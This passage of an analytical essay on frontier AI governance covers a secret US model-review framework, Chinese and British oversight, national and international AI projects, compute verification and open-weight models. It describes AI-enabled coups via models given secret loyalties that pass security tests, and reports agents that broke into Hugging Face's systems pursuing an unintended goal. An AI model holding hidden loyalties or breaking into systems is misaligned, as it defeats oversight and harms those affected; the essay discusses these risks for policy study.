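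Another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the developer would store the model under high security, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single agency in charge.

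The framework leaves out open-weight models. This protects researchers and small companies from a secret review, but nobody can withdraw such a model after release. If the purpose is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, an open-weight model with those abilities would need review before release even more than a closed one.

Small developers still had reason to complain. Axios reported that companies not invited to the White House's briefing knew nothing about the framework's contents. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A large developer that has read the rules can design its tests to meet them, while a new company may not know whether they apply to its model.

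The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies that had signed the White House accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that they agreed on dates for four of the accord's main goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. These dates make it easier to check whether the companies keep their promises, but outsiders still have no comparable way to check whether officials are following their own framework.

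### Was there a real danger?

Defenders of the June controls can point out that Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at hacking and that only Fable 5's safeguards kept the same abilities from the public. If officials believed someone had found a way past those safeguards, waiting for Congress to pass a law would have been irresponsible. A temporary shutdown is also much easier to reverse than a large cyberattack. A senior official told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that Lutnick was "fixing a problem".

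Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank opposed to the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Anthropic replied that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new models, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. That seems right as a general rule. The government may have had other evidence it could not share, but outsiders cannot give it much credit for evidence they cannot check.

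Some people suspected that the controls were retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The administration's allies denied it, and their denial has some support, because officials also restricted GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI was on much better terms with the government. Officials were gentler with OpenAI, which got a request in advance and kept some customers, but Fable 5 was already public when they learned of the problem. Security was therefore probably at least part of the reason, though the dispute could still have affected how harshly officials acted.

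The critics' main complaint applies whatever the motive. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the system may be worse than an AI version of the US drug regulator. Londoño dislikes that idea too, but a regulator set up by Congress has to give reasons and companies can appeal, whereas Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations.

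The Center for American Progress wants a stronger government than Cato does, including the legal power to restrict a model temporarily, but it has similar worries about the current one. It imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public might not find out if it did.

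The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, suspects that the administration is acting out of confusion more than favouritism. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration does not seem to know what a company must do to satisfy it. Axios' account is consistent with that view. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved.

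The large developers best placed to challenge this system may have a reason not to. Just Security argues that companies confident of their access to the White House could gain more from informal influence than from a law that treats everyone alike. Anthropic, which does have a reason to object, wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Courts can restrain a government, but they work slowly compared with AI. The appeals court ruled on the Pentagon's designation about seven months after the dispute began, while the June controls lasted 18 days and GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks of its limited release. A company with a new model to sell will usually prefer a deal to a lawsuit, even when it thinks it would win, and each deal leaves the limits of the government's power untested.

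The US government showed in 2026 that it can stop a model quickly, which no outside evaluator can do. One brief intervention is too little evidence to judge whether the government would stop the right models, and officials have kept private the criteria that would help people judge the next intervention.

### Registration in China and testing in Britain

China has a more formal system. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how the government first required internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public. Registration then became licensing, as officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and consistent with "core socialist values".

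Loesel, who works for a free-market think tank, wrote this in May as a warning about American plans. The two countries differ a great deal, since American companies can sue the government and criticise it in public. But the Chinese case shows how a review of one danger can grow into control over a model's answers about politics. Officials who can already delay a product can add another condition without seeking new powers.

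China also controls exports of AI technology. Companies need a licence to export technologies on a government list, and in August 2020 China added some AI technologies to it, including ones that use personal data to recommend content. The list is public, so a company can check it before making a deal abroad, whereas Anthropic learned about the American controls when they took effect.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a much milder form of state involvement. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It studies and tests the most capable models, often before release, but it is not a regulator. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot order them to delay a model. It was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

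This arrangement avoids some of the problems in Washington and Beijing. The institute cannot grant or withhold approval, so companies have less reason to lobby it and politicians have less opportunity to use it against their enemies. It also gives the British government technical staff who can explain a warning to a minister. But the institute, like METR and Apollo Research, depends on developers' goodwill for access, and a developer can ignore its findings.

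Britain also has little control over American companies. When the United States barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, British hospitals and businesses lost access along with everyone else, and the ban would have covered the institute's British staff too. A government that only tests models can find out whether one is dangerous, but may still have no say in what happens to it.

### One national project

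Some people think governments should build the most powerful AI themselves. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI at least as good as people at every mental task. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could handle AI far more capable than people. He expected the US government to start its own project by 2027 or 2028.

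A single government project would have some advantages. Soldiers and intelligence agencies could guard the models' parameters better than most companies can. American developers would no longer race one another, so a project with a one-year lead could spend some of that year on safety tests. Elected leaders, rather than a few executives, would decide what to build.

However, the race between countries would continue and might get worse. China would probably find an American military project more threatening than several competing companies and might respond with a larger project of its own.

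Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) raise a different objection in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

1. A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
2. Someone in charge of developing AI could give it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass their security tests, for example, and then help with a coup after the armed forces had started using them.
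3. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade people, hack computers and design weapons, until nobody else could resist them.

A single national project would make all of these easier. Its leaders would have the best AI in the country, and no rival developer would have a comparable system to detect a plot or defend against it. Fewer outsiders could search the models for secret loyalties, especially if the project were classified. The president might command both the project and the armed forces that used its models.

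### The people who can refuse

Rulers today need thousands of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out of the building, and many soldiers moved slowly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law within three hours of the declaration.

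Officials can be an obstacle too. A clerk can lose a file, a tax inspector can decline to investigate the president's critics, and either can call a journalist. Surveillance also takes many people. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time to watch a population of roughly 16 million.

AI could do more and more of these jobs. A government might begin with models that sort benefit claims and summarise intercepted messages, then let them choose whom to investigate. Its army might replace drone pilots with software. Each change could save money and seem sensible on its own. But even if no one planned a coup, a few people might eventually be able to carry out an order that once needed the cooperation of thousands.

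A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose a plot needs the help of *n* people, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is

P = 0.95ⁿ

If each of 100 people in a plot independently had a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all of them would do so is about 0.6%. If AI did the work of 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five would all keep the secret is about 77%. These figures are only illustrative, because real soldiers and officials often wait to see what their colleagues do instead of deciding independently. But a plot with fewer participants generally has fewer chances to fail.

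Hardin's account of trust gives another reason to worry, because a government that no longer needed its soldiers and taxpayers would have less incentive to consider their interests. Elections might continue, but a leader who lost one could safely ignore the result.

AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers set rules against using AI for coups, check models for hidden loyalties and share the most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. These measures would help most if no single person could retrain the models or switch off their safeguards.

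Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, two of the uses of AI that would most reduce a ruler's need for cooperative people. A company has a poor claim to decide military policy, but its refusal to support these uses might still help limit a ruler's power, as a soldier's refusal can.

The case against a single government project also has limits. A company's chief executive could build secret loyalties into a model too, and might find it easier than a president whose project was overseen by Congress and the courts. Having several developers would also give spies more targets. People who fear foreign theft or a reckless race more than a coup may therefore prefer one project. A government that built one could reduce the risk of a coup by giving the legislature its own technical staff inside the project and requiring their consent before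 anyone changed whose orders the models follow.

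## Could an international institution be trusted where companies and states are not?

Even a well-supervised national project would answer only to one country's citizens, but people everywhere could suffer if someone stole its models or nobody could control them. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, British patients and business owners had no vote on the decision. An international institution could give them some say, at least through their own government.

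An international institution could also let rival countries check one another. If American and Chinese inspectors examined the same data centre together, each would have a reason to report what the other would rather overlook. Neither government would have to trust the other, as long as it trusted its own inspectors. Their findings could matter a great deal to a government that would slow its AI development if it knew its rivals were doing the same. Common rules would also make it harder for a developer to avoid a strict regulator by moving its computers abroad.

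But international institutions have no police, and they depend on their strongest members for money, staff and equipment. A powerful country may be able to block any punishment, as with nuclear safeguards. International institutions are also slow. Governments did not agree on the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard terms for inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

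### Four jobs for an international institution

Researchers at universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote an early and influential paper on the subject, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It describes four bodies that the world might need, each with a different job.

| Job | Existing model | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Build agreement among experts about benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel | Political pressure, and little research to draw on |
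| Set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | The civil aviation and nuclear agencies | AI changes faster than standards, and countries may not join |
| Share access to the most capable AI | Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines | People could misuse the same models, and access alone may not help much |
| Do safety research together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Developers may refuse access to their models, and may lose their own safety researchers |

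Safety research and standard-setting need different members. Safety research could start with a few governments and developers that already worry about the risks. A standard adopted only by those governments would not cover the places where a careless developer would most like to work, but a larger group would take longer to agree on a standard.

Ho and colleagues suggested several ways to persuade countries to join. Governments could refuse to import AI from countries that don't meet the standards, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without the aviation agency's certification. They could also make access to AI or computing power depend on joining. Many countries follow international rules against money laundering without being full members of the body that sets them, because they think the rules serve their interests.

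Sharing access could be the hardest job to do well. A free AI model would do little for a clinic without reliable electricity or trained staff, but it might help a hostile government a lot.

### The panel that now exists

The first of these jobs now belongs to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025. It has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer.

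Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. It has no authority to inspect a data centre, demand a company's records or stop a model, and its work excludes military AI.

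Even so, the US government objected to it. According to the Inquirer, an American representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The representative also complained that the selection of members from more than 2,600 candidates had not been transparent. That complaint may be fair, but the panel has no authority over AI for the United States to cede. If a body that only writes reports meets this much resistance, one with inspectors would probably meet more.

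The UN's AI panel is more independent of governments than its climate panel, whose summaries need approval from member governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the AI panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The resolution creating the panel also left its working procedures vague.

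The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, which is much faster than the climate panel's six or seven years for each round of reports. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and a faster report helps only if governments are willing to act on incomplete evidence.

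A report can be political even when its tone is neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Governments that copy the definition might write laws that make it harder to hold those people responsible. The criticism seems reasonable, though Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel's report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

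In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The panel explained that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. It concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

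The brief appeared about two months after OpenAI's audit, which is quick for the UN. But the panel depends on what companies and researchers disclose, so it could not have uncovered the incident. It may not be permanent either, since the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology.

### Chips as a reward for joining

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed a much stronger system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (written in 2024, posted in 2025) describes four institutions that governments could build up over years or decades.

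The first is regulation within each country. Developers would initially tell their government about any very large training run they planned. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission both to start the run and to release the model. Auditors would check how the largest data centres used their chips. A company that refused to cooperate could not buy enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

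The second is an International AI Agency, which would turn national rules into common standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes. At first it might only check that companies had published the documents they promised, and inspectors would not visit data centres until much later.

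Belfield wants this agency to promote AI as well as make it safe, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission is a reason for caution, because it had both jobs and tended to favor promotion when they conflicted. The danger would be smaller if the agency had no role in getting new models built and instead helped countries use ones that had already passed its tests.

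A treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept the agency's inspections. A country could import the newest chips for large data centres if it joined and the agency found that it followed the standards. If it refused to join or failed an inspection, the other members would stop selling to it until it complied. It would keep the chips it already had, but they would soon fall behind the newest ones.

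Belfield argues that this is feasible because so few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. The chips concerned are also only about 0.00026% of all chips, so the treaty would not affect ordinary computers. The members would build the system in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a register records who owns it. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin.
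2. Every seller has to record who receives a chip, and inspectors check a random sample. If a chip disappears, its last recorded owner is responsible.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. For example, a chip might have to answer a coded message within a set time, since a slow answer could show that someone had moved it to another country.
4. Members refuse to sell large numbers of chips to countries that have not joined the agency.

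Some of these features could do more than track a chip. One would make a chip slow down or stop unless an outside party kept renewing its permission to run. Another would prevent a large training run from starting until several parties had approved it. An international agency with a share in that approval could stop a model, a power that nuclear inspectors never had over a reactor. The agency's strongest member would also be tempted to take over that power.

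The reward works only if the sellers stay united, and US policy on selling chips to China has already changed direction several times. Withholding it is also better at keeping a country away from the most capable models than from a particular dangerous ability. As developers learn to train models with less computing, a country with only its old chips could eventually reach that ability.

The reward also has the least influence over the United States, where many of the best chips are designed and most leading developers are based. American allies have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need and the most advanced factories are in Taiwan. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they would find it hard to refuse an American request.

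Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of Chinese anger about export controls and American fears of spying. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to set up, but it would then mainly inspect countries that already trusted one another fairly well, and Chinese and American developers would still be racing.

### Building AI together

Belfield's fourth institution would train frontier models itself. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would share the cost, and the project would buy the newest chips first. Existing developers would not have to stop, but they would find it harder to compete as the project bought more of these chips, and they might join.

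Belfield ranks this project above both private companies and a purely American project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. An American project comes first on security, and private companies come first on feasibility, since they already exist. These rankings are Belfield's judgements. The ranking on misuse is plausible because a president would have trouble hiding a plot from a dozen allied governments with staff inside the project.

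The protection the allies would provide depends on who owns such a project, who votes and who can leave. Advocates often suggest copying CERN, where European countries share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. *Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank CFG, proposes a laboratory for trustworthy AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. European countries would join first, along with trusted partners such as Britain and Canada. Two expert boards would advise on the laboratory's mission and on when to release its work, but the member countries would keep ultimate control. The Science|Business article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the EU's existing initiatives fall far short of such a laboratory.

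CERN is an imperfect template for an international AI institution because it does basic physics and publishes its results. A thief would learn little from CERN's data that was not going to be published anyway, but could use a stolen frontier model immediately.

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, dealt with a more commercial and strategic technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set it up in 1964. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over some Europeans. On a few urgent matters, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days, which was exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia had together. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block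 them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's satellites covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its first agreement had required the members to negotiate a permanent one, which capped the American share of the votes at 40% from 1973. A dominant country had accepted a rule that would probably reduce its power, and then gave up some of that power. But the United States could accept a smaller say over telephone calls more easily than over AI that might decide wars.

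Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the idea to AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

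| | Who owns it? | Who decides? | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | The member countries | Each country has one vote | Yes. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983 |
| Intelsat in 1964 | The members, who invested in it | Votes depended on use, and the United States had most of them | Yes |
| Belfield's allied project | Governments and companies would share the investment | The United States, after consulting the others | Yes |
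| Forethought's project | The United States would have 52%, the other founders 15%, and other countries and investors the rest | Countries would vote according to their shares, with extra rules for major decisions | The draft treaty does not say |

Under Forethought's rules, the United States could decide most votes alone. But a major decision, such as when to deploy a model or what principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Four of the smaller founders could therefore block the release of a model. The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, so the United States could apparently approve one by itself.

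The plan also tries to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI exists. Half of the computers would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. These protections would be stronger than Belfield's, which rest mainly on the allies' freedom to withdraw. Withdrawing could hurt the project while it still needed their money and chips, but much less after it had built AGI.

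Both plans would leave a few rich countries to decide for everyone else. Forethought admits that its group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but argues that a larger one may be impossible. Its plan would reserve a tenth of the shares for countries that agreed not to train rival models. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would speed up AI. Forethought accepts this in return for more control over when to pause, but that would be a bad trade if the members disagreed about pausing.

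### What inspectors would have to check

Any of these agreements would need a way to catch cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the problem into what countries declare and what they hide. For declared work, inspectors would have to confirm that a developer trained a model as it said and that the model got the reported test results. To detect hidden work, they would also have to account for all the computing in known data centres and make sure that nobody had a secret one.

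Accounting for computing resembles accounting for plutonium. If a data centre has *N* chips, each can do *r* operations per second, and they run at a fraction *u* of full speed for *t* seconds, the unexplained computing is

U = N × r × u × t − D

where D is the total the operator has declared. Suppose 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40% of full speed for 90 days. They perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator declares only 4.2 × 10²⁵, the missing 2 × 10²⁵ would be enough to train a model above the European Union's threshold.

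Inspectors might estimate the total number of operations from the electricity the chips used. But if such estimates could be wrong by 10%, the one for a data centre ten times as large could be off by 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times the European threshold. Inspectors would need other evidence too, as they do at large plutonium plants.

They could partly check the declared training by repeating random parts of it on computers that both sides trusted. If 5% of the parts were false, checking 60 of them would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false part. This assumes that the developer cannot write code that passes the check while secretly doing something else. Nobody had a reliable test for such code when Baker and colleagues wrote.

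They describe six methods, which were at very different stages in July 2025.

| Method | State in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | Ready to use, but depends on someone speaking up |
| Interviewing staff | Used in other fields, but people may lie successfully |
| Spying by national intelligence agencies | In use, but hard for other countries to confirm |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions common, but not yet secure enough against a determined government |
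| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Needed more design and testing |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Needed more design, testing and trusted computers to analyse the results |

The methods that were ready relied on people, and a determined government could probably have evaded the ones that relied on equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic. It concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, with political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. It also lists work that has to start early, such as tracking existing chips and building data centres that rivals both trust.

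A stricter agreement would be harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning large training runs but letting people keep using existing models. It suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because training usually requires thousands of chips to share their results constantly, while answering a user's question needs far fewer chips. This distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its training producing answers.

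Even perfect inspection would show only that developers had followed the rules, which might not make anyone safer. Baker and colleagues considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a smaller model with a dangerous ability could escape notice. They also warn that inspection can expose secrets and concentrate power. If inspectors can switch off chips as well as monitor them, they would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

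### The case for a network

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, would rather keep the present mixture of national regulators, safety institutes, standards bodies and groups of allied countries than create a single agency. They call centralising AI governance premature because AI changes quickly and no single body could understand all its uses. Allied countries can also cooperate more closely than the whole UN can. If one body fails or a government captures it, the others can carry on.

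Kerry and colleagues compare this with the Internet, which works without a central government. Several organisations of engineers, companies and officials maintain the standards that let its networks exchange data. They acknowledge that the comparison also shows a weakness, since engineers had to add much of the Internet's security and privacy protection after people already depended on it.

A network of national institutes would probably find faults better than a single agency. Suppose eight institutes test the same model independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious danger. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. The institutes could share their methods and warn one another without waiting for a treaty.

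The network would be worse at stopping a developer that can choose where to work. If the developer needs only one of eight countries to allow a dangerous training run, all eight have to refuse. Even if each is independently 95% likely to refuse, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Countries could keep the network for testing and agree on one binding rule for the largest training runs, with a small agency to count the chips. That agency would need much less authority than one that governed every use of AI, but it would still need the United States and China to let its inspectors in.

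## Should advanced AI be held by a few, spread widely, or not built?

If a company, a national government or an international project controlled the most capable AI, relatively few people would hold that power. Choosing the most trustworthy of the three makes sense only if control should be concentrated. Some people would rather spread advanced AI widely, so that nobody has to rely much on any one holder. Others think nobody should be allowed to build its most powerful forms.

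### The case for a few holders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one through luck, and that they cannot undo an invention once it is made.

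Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery, without uranium or plutonium. A government could have closed every physics department, but students would have guessed the reason and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Sooner or later, extortionists, people seeking revenge and the curious would have destroyed many cities.

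The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the crimes that nearly everyone condemns.
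2. Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false. An AI model might be a black ball if it could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus and anyone could download it. The same model would be much less dangerous if only a few closely watched holders had it.

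Bostrom says that protection against every possible black ball of this kind would require real-time surveillance of people all over the world. Narrower measures could cover particular dangers. For example, a few monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that other laboratories would not need their own machines.

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that policies designed around unlikely, extreme cases tend to be bad. His point about data is fair, but past trends might not reveal a black ball in advance, since a single invention could break them. That also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, which is a good reason not to build a permanent surveillance system based on it alone.

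Concentrating advanced AI in a few hands has another advantage even if everyone means well, because fewer people can act on a mistaken judgment. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea, a landowner named Thomas Austin. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. Similarly, the developer least worried about a new model is the most likely to build it.

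If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of wrongly going ahead with something harmful, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose ten developers can each release a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance of at least one mistaken release is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty developers it is 64%.

The formula assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a bad release would be closer to 5%. Developers who know about the curse can also allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each member of a group should be as the group grows, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who take their own fallibility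 into account largely escape the problem. Such caution would help ten careful scientists who share a goal more than ten companies, because each company gains by releasing its model before the others.

### When the holder is the danger

Having fewer holders reduces the number of people who can make a mistake, but it doesn't stop a holder from abusing the model, perhaps to seize power in an AI-enabled coup. Suppose a single holder has a 10% chance of abusing the model. If three holders must all consent to any dangerous use, and each independently has a 10% chance of consenting to an abuse, the risk falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%.

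Three developers with a model each would not provide this protection, because any of them could abuse its own model without the others' consent. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Having several models still helps, because the other two developers might be able to resist the abuser.

Shared interests can destroy most of the gain from vetoes. Let *s* be the chance that the three holders' interests coincide so closely that they all decide as one. The risk of abuse is then

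P = s × 0.1 + (1 − s) × 0.1³

| Who can authorise an abuse? | Risk |
|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% |
| Any one of three holders with separate models | 27% |
| Three independent holders, who must all agree | 0.1% |
| Three who must all agree, with a 10% chance of acting as one | 1.1% |
| Three who must all agree, with a 50% chance of acting as one | 5% |

A 10% chance that the three holders act as one makes the risk about eleven times higher. They might be three directors with shares in the same company, or three agency heads whom the same president can dismiss. Adding more holders of the same kind would hardly help. With ten holders and the same 10% chance, the risk would still be 1%. Having one holder who really wants something different would reduce the risk more than adding seven who don't.

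Vetoes can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If each of three holders has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful model, there is a 27% chance that at least one will block it. A wrongful veto matters little for a slightly better chatbot, but it could matter a lot for a tool that hospitals need to repair their software during a wave of attacks.

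### The case for spreading it widely

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They use the term non-proliferation for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licensing and bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whoever causes it.

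One of their objections is that non-proliferation would not work for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper. If somebody leaked a model's parameters, a society that had relied on restricting access might have few other defences ready.

They also argue that concentration creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of those products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build such models, only their researchers have enough access to study them closely.

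Narayanan and Kapoor would put more defences where attacks do their damage. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Better screening of DNA orders would help whether the design came from an AI model or a textbook. Bostrom's proposal for monitored DNA companies is quite similar, so the two sides disagree less here than their general positions suggest.

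The follow-up cites software security as a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders still benefited greatly from these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that security was worse in the early days of the Internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that restricting access to a new model may help in the short run. But they think non-proliferation can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and decide which new ones anyone could release, and it would face the same demands with the next powerful technology.

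The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the original essay, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The speed of ordinary adoption may not matter much for misuse, because, as Kapoor and Narayanan agree, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise its work.

More seriously, they admit that encouraging competition and open models, which would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, could make it harder to control AI far more capable than people. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. They also say that the US government has invested too little in resilience, because resilience requires legislators, agencies and many others to work together. If that continues, a society that gave up on restricting AI could also lack good defences.

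### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's parameters spreads it about as widely as possible. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the benefits. People can run such an open-weight model privately, adapt it and study it, and its developer cannot change it or take it away. In June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, a British hospital that relied on an open-weight model would not have lost it.

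Open models can also serve people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that works on their phones without a signal.

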